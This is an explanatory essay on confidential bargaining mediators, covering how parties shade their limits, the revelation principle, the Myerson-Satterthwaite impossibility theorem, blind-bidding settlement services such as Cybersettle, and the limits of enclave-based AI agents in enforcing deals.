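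This makes a quarter of the answers to honest questions wrong. If the mediator gave the true answer only 55% of the time, it would protect the secret better, but its answer would be little better than a coin toss. Noise works much better for statistics about large groups. If one inventor out of 10,000 changes their reserve price, the number who would accept $5 million changes by at most one, so a random error of a few units can hide each inventor's price and hardly affect the total. In a mediation, the answer depends entirely on one inventor's secret, so noise cannot hide the secret without making the answer unreliable.

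Even asking for a session can reveal something. Schlegel and Sun give the example of an oil company that wants to buy someone's house, which suggests there is oil underneath. Similarly, a rumour that a large company wants to buy a small one can raise the small company's share price before talks begin. Schlegel and Sun suggest that negotiators who forget could explore such deals in private. That protects what they say to each other, but somebody at the small company still has to agree to the meeting. The companies in an industry could hide their interest by all sending agents to a session every month, whether or not they wanted a deal.

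### What the mediator cannot see

A mediator can examine only what the parties give it. Some secrets contain the evidence needed to judge them, and others don't.

| What a party submits | What a perfect mediator can find out by reading it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical proof | Whether it is valid | Whether the party has already sold it to someone else |
| A program | What it does when it runs | Whether the party wrote it or stole it |
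| A design for a machine | Whether it fits known physics | Whether a factory can build it at the stated cost |
| A valuation, such as "I would pay $80,000" | Nothing beyond the number | Whether it is the party's real limit |
| An intention, such as "I will not enter your market" | Nothing beyond the promise | Whether the party will keep it |
| A set of documents | What the documents say | Whether the party has withheld others |

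Sometimes the mediator can draw conclusions from what is missing. Schlegel and Sun mention a 1981 result by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom about sellers who can prove how good their product is. Suppose everyone knows the engineer has a report scoring the blades' durability from 1 to 10. An engineer with a 10 would show it. A missing report would then mean a 9 at best, so an engineer with a 9 would show it too, and so on down the scale until a missing report meant a 1. An enclave makes this argument stronger, because the engineer can no longer say that showing the report would give away the method. But the argument fails if nobody knows whether the engineer has a report.

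Signed data can help the mediator check facts that somebody else has recorded. If a testing laboratory signs its results, the program in the enclave can check the signature and reject any result the engineer has altered. A bank could sign an account balance in the same way. Schlegel and Sun imagine a dating service that checks people's reading habits in private and confirms only that they love books. A bookshop's signed list of purchases would support such a claim, though it would not prove that the buyer had read the books.

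A signature shows who recorded the data and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the engineer gave the laboratory typical blades rather than the best ones, or that the engineer submitted every result. If the laboratory ran ten tests and the method failed seven of them, the engineer could submit only the three signed successes. The laboratory could prevent this by signing a list of all ten, but the engineer might have used a second laboratory.

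Nobody can sign a valuation in this way. The insurer's records might show that it paid $80,000 for a similar claim last year, but not how much it would pay for this one. When two sides bargain over a price, whether they reach a deal depends on these numbers, which nobody can check.

### Why both sides misstate their limits

The claimant would accept as little as $60,000 and the insurer would pay up to $80,000, so any settlement in between would benefit both. If both told the mediator their real limits, it would settle the case at $70,000. But each side can shift the settlement by misstating its limit. As long as a settlement is still possible, every $1,000 the claimant adds to its stated minimum raises the settlement by $500.

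Suppose the claimant knows only that the insurer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and expects the insurer to report it honestly. If the claimant also reports honestly, the settlement will exceed the claimant's limit by $4,000 on average, counting failed talks as zero. If the claimant asks for about $73,000 instead, the talks fail more often, but the average gain rises to about $5,300. Economists call this shading, and the insurer has the same reason to do it by offering less than its limit.

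When both sides shade, each also has to allow for the other's shading. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) reports the strategies that the economists Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out for this case. If the claimant's limit c and the insurer's limit v are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, the claimant asks for 2c/3 + $25,000 and the insurer offers 2v/3 + $8,333. With limits of $60,000 and $80,000, the claimant asks for $65,000 and the insurer offers $61,667, so they fail to settle and lose a possible gain of $20,000.

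### The revelation principle

The revelation principle allows economists to examine all possible bargaining rules at once. For any way of bargaining, however complicated, and the strategies people would use in it, one can imagine a mediator that asks both sides for their real limits, works out what each would have done, and imposes the result. Nobody gains by lying to this mediator, because a lie would only make it play a worse strategy on the liar's behalf. So if no mediator of this kind can achieve a certain result, no haggling can either, even between AI agents.

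If the mediator does the shading itself, both sides can report their limits honestly and get the same outcome as when they shade their own offers and split the difference. It settles the case only if the insurer's limit (v) is at least $25,000 above the claimant's (c), at a price of (c + v + $50,000)/3. If the claimant's limit is $60,000 and the insurer's is $80,000, the mediator must refuse to settle, even though the limits it was given show that a settlement would help both sides.

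According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the principle assumes a referee who can stick to the rule even after learning everyone's limits. A human mediator who saw limits of $60,000 and $80,000 would be tempted to tell the parties they had a deal. If people expected that, they would shade their numbers again. An enclave suits this role better because an attested program applies the rule it started with. But it can't stop the two sides from meeting again after a refusal, and if they expect to, they have a reason to shade their numbers in the first session.

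### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no way of bargaining can complete every trade that would benefit both sides if the following conditions hold:

- One seller and one buyer bargain over a single item that they cannot divide.
- Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value.
- The two values are independent, the ranges overlap, and any value within each range is possible.
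- Both care only about their average gain in money, not about risk.
- Either can stay away if they expect to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts money in.

In the dispute, the claimant is the seller, and the item is the right to sue.

In the standard example, a seller's cost c and a buyer's value v are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that under any rule that meets these conditions, v exceeds c by an average of at least 1/2 in the trades that go through. If every beneficial trade went through, the average would be only 1/3, so some beneficial trades must fail. The best possible rule gives up those with the smallest gains, allowing trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4.

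The gap d = v − c has a probability density of 1 − d when it is positive, so the average gain under the best rule is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64.

Integrating from 0 gives 1/6, the gain if every beneficial trade took place. The best rule captures 84% of this possible gain, although 44% of the beneficial trades fail. In lawsuits with limits between $0 and $100,000, the average gain per case would be about $14,100 instead of $16,700. Splitting the difference achieves the $14,100 average when both sides use the strategies described above, so a cleverer mediator could not do better on average.

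The theorem still allows a subsidy to remove the incentive to lie. If the insurer paid the claimant's stated limit and the claimant received the insurer's, neither could get a better price by lying, because each side's number would affect only whether they settled. In the example, the insurer would pay $60,000 and the claimant would receive $80,000, so someone else would have to supply the other $20,000. Over many cases, this subsidy would equal the total gain from settling, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would work.

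A mediator that charges a fee makes matters worse. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that a broker who controls all trade and maximizes profit would allow trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2. This rule loses half of the possible gain, and the broker keeps half of the rest. A company that hosted an industry's only trusted mediator would have the same incentive.

### Ways around the theorem

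Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to some bargains because they don't meet its conditions. If everyone knows that the claimant would always accept $50,000 and that the insurer would always be willing to pay $55,000, a fixed price of $52,000 settles every case. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is 1 or 4, the buyer's is 0 or 3, and a price of 2 allows every beneficial trade.

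Shared ownership helps too. Suppose two research groups each own half of a patent, and each group's value for the whole patent is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 million. Under a rule described in the Ohio State notes, both report their values, and the group that reports the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that value. If the values are $9 million and $3 million, the first group pays $3 million, and each group ends up $1.5 million better off. Neither gains on average by lying because, unlike a claimant and an insurer, neither knows when it reports whether it will be the buyer or the seller.

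Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties with private information can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. A claimant with medical bills may be more likely to meet one of these conditions than an insurer with thousands of cases.

The parties can also bargain over more than money. A claimant might care most about being paid this month, while the insurer cares most about keeping the settlement secret. *Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* studies rules that never leave a possible gain unused and make honesty each side's best choice whatever the other does. Such rules exist if the parties' preferences for compromise meet a condition that the paper calls quid pro quo. Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt (2026) write in *Experimental investigation of ODR systems* that only a limited range of two-issue disputes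 allows such rules.

The theorem assumes that the players cannot prove their valuations to each other. The NDAI model avoids the theorem because neither side has to report a value. The agents can calculate the gain from what they read and know, and this gain is positive whenever the seller needs the buyer.

This escape works only if everyone who reads the idea would value it the same. Suppose the hardening method's value to the investor also depends on unannounced plans for the factories, and the engineer's alternative is a job offer that only the engineer knows about. Each side then has a private valuation again, and if the two ranges overlap, the theorem applies. The agents could narrow the ranges by reading the factory plans and the offer letter, but neither document shows how much the engineer would dislike the job.

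### Blind bidding for settlements

Lawyers have used a simple confidential mediator for this kind of bargain since the 1990s. In Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration*, trial lawyer Charlie Brofman recalls a 1995 case in which neither side would name its real figure. Each side wrote its figure down for a court clerk, who was to signal approval if the gap was no more than a few thousand dollars and otherwise destroy the papers. The figures were less than $1,000 apart, and the lawyers split the difference.

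Brofman co-founded Cybersettle, an online service that does the clerk's job. Each side enters figures that the other cannot see. If the insurer's offer reaches the claimant's demand, the case settles halfway between them. If it doesn't, neither side learns the other's number. Each round allows three attempts, and the number of rounds is unlimited. Entering a figure just to test the other side's limit is risky, because the case settles if the offer reaches the demand.

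Claims Journal (2004) reported that Cybersettle had handled 83,000 transactions, with settlements worth more than $500 million. Government Technology gives later totals of more than 90,000 transactions and $600 million. Most claims were below $50,000, though the largest was $12.5 million. About 60% of the cases entered were settled within 60 days.

New York City, which faces about 24,000 claims a year, began a trial of the service in February 2004. An official said the city had been reluctant to name its best figure before a lawsuit, because that figure would become the starting point if the case went to court. The city reached its first 200 settlements in about 90 days, at an average of just over $11,000. It said the same types of claim averaged about $27,500 in litigation. But easy claims may have settled first, so the difference doesn't reliably measure what the service saved.

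These figures come from the company and the city, and they don't show how many worthwhile settlements failed. In *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, Gabuthy and Marchand (2004) tested a version of blind bidding with 160 people in a laboratory. Each person played a plaintiff or a defendant for 40 rounds, with a new private limit each round. In half of the sessions, a case settled only if the defendant's offer reached the plaintiff's demand. In the other half, a case also settled if the offer would have reached the demand when raised by 30%, and the settlement was then the midpoint between the offer and the demand. Many real services used this tolerance to help parties close a small gap.

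| | No tolerance | 30% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Cases settled | 65.4% | 63.5% |
| Offer reached the demand without help | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| Defendants' average offer, compared with their limit | 5–6% below | 14–27% below |
| Plaintiffs' average demand, compared with their limit | 32–73% above | 48–69% above |

The tolerance did not increase settlements, because defendants responded by offering less. Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand (2008) conclude in *Does resorting to online dispute resolution promote agreements?*, the published version of the study, that the rule "tends to chill bargaining". Without the tolerance, defendants had been nearly honest, because the settlement price was the plaintiff's demand and a low offer could lose them the deal but not lower the price. Given the ranges of the limits, a settlement was possible in about 83% of the pairings, so roughly a fifth of the possible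 settlements failed with or without the tolerance.

An AI mediator could try to correct for the shading. Hakimov (2026), in *Online Dispute Resolution*, registered an experiment with a planned 3,200 participants in which an algorithm does this. When two requests are incompatible, the algorithm uses earlier bids to estimate what each person would really accept, then recommends a compromise. According to a July update to the plan, bids were not significantly different with the algorithm than without it. The registry has no results yet on whether more pairs reached agreement. The participants played only four rounds, and an insurer with thousands of cases would have much more time to learn that the mediator adds something to low offers. Once both sides know how the algorithm works, the theorem applies to it as it does to any other bargaining rule.

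### After the deal

After the sale, the engineer can still sell the hardening method to a rival. Suppose the method is worth $10 million to the investor as its only user, but $4 million if a rival has it too. An investor who expects a second sale will pay at most $4 million, which is no more than the engineer could have earned alone. The engineer would therefore benefit from a binding promise not to sell again, but the enclave cannot enforce one.

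In Schlegel and Sun's story about the KGB, the buyer can make the seller take the forgetting pill too, so that the seller cannot sell the list of names twice. An enclave can make the engineer's AI agent forget the recipe, but not the engineer. It also cannot stop the investor from reselling the recipe.

Some secrets never have to leave the enclave. Schlegel and Sun discuss one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. They also describe someone on holiday who lets a model read all their email and pass on only urgent family news. Similarly, the engineer could sell use of the method by supplying a sealed controller for the investor's furnace. But the investor could put a thermometer in the furnace and record the settings.

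An enclave also can't make people keep their agreements. It can release a payment or a file, but it can't drop a lawsuit or install a furnace. If the engineer has promised six months of help, the parties could hold back $500,000 of the price until the work is done. But somebody has to tell the program whether the engineer did the work, and the investor could save $500,000 by denying it. They would need a neutral inspector or a court to decide. The enclave can at least give the court a signed copy of the terms, so neither side can dispute what they agreed to.

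A mediator can still be useful when no court exists. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, by Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, starts from a theoretical result that a mediator can make peace between two opponents more likely even if it knows less than they do and can't enforce anything. Each opponent privately tells the mediator how strong it is, and the mediator recommends how to divide what they are fighting over. The recommendation prevents a fight only if both opponents expect to do at least as well by accepting it as by fighting. If one opponent grows stronger after the settlement, it may have more to gain from attacking than from keeping to the settlement.
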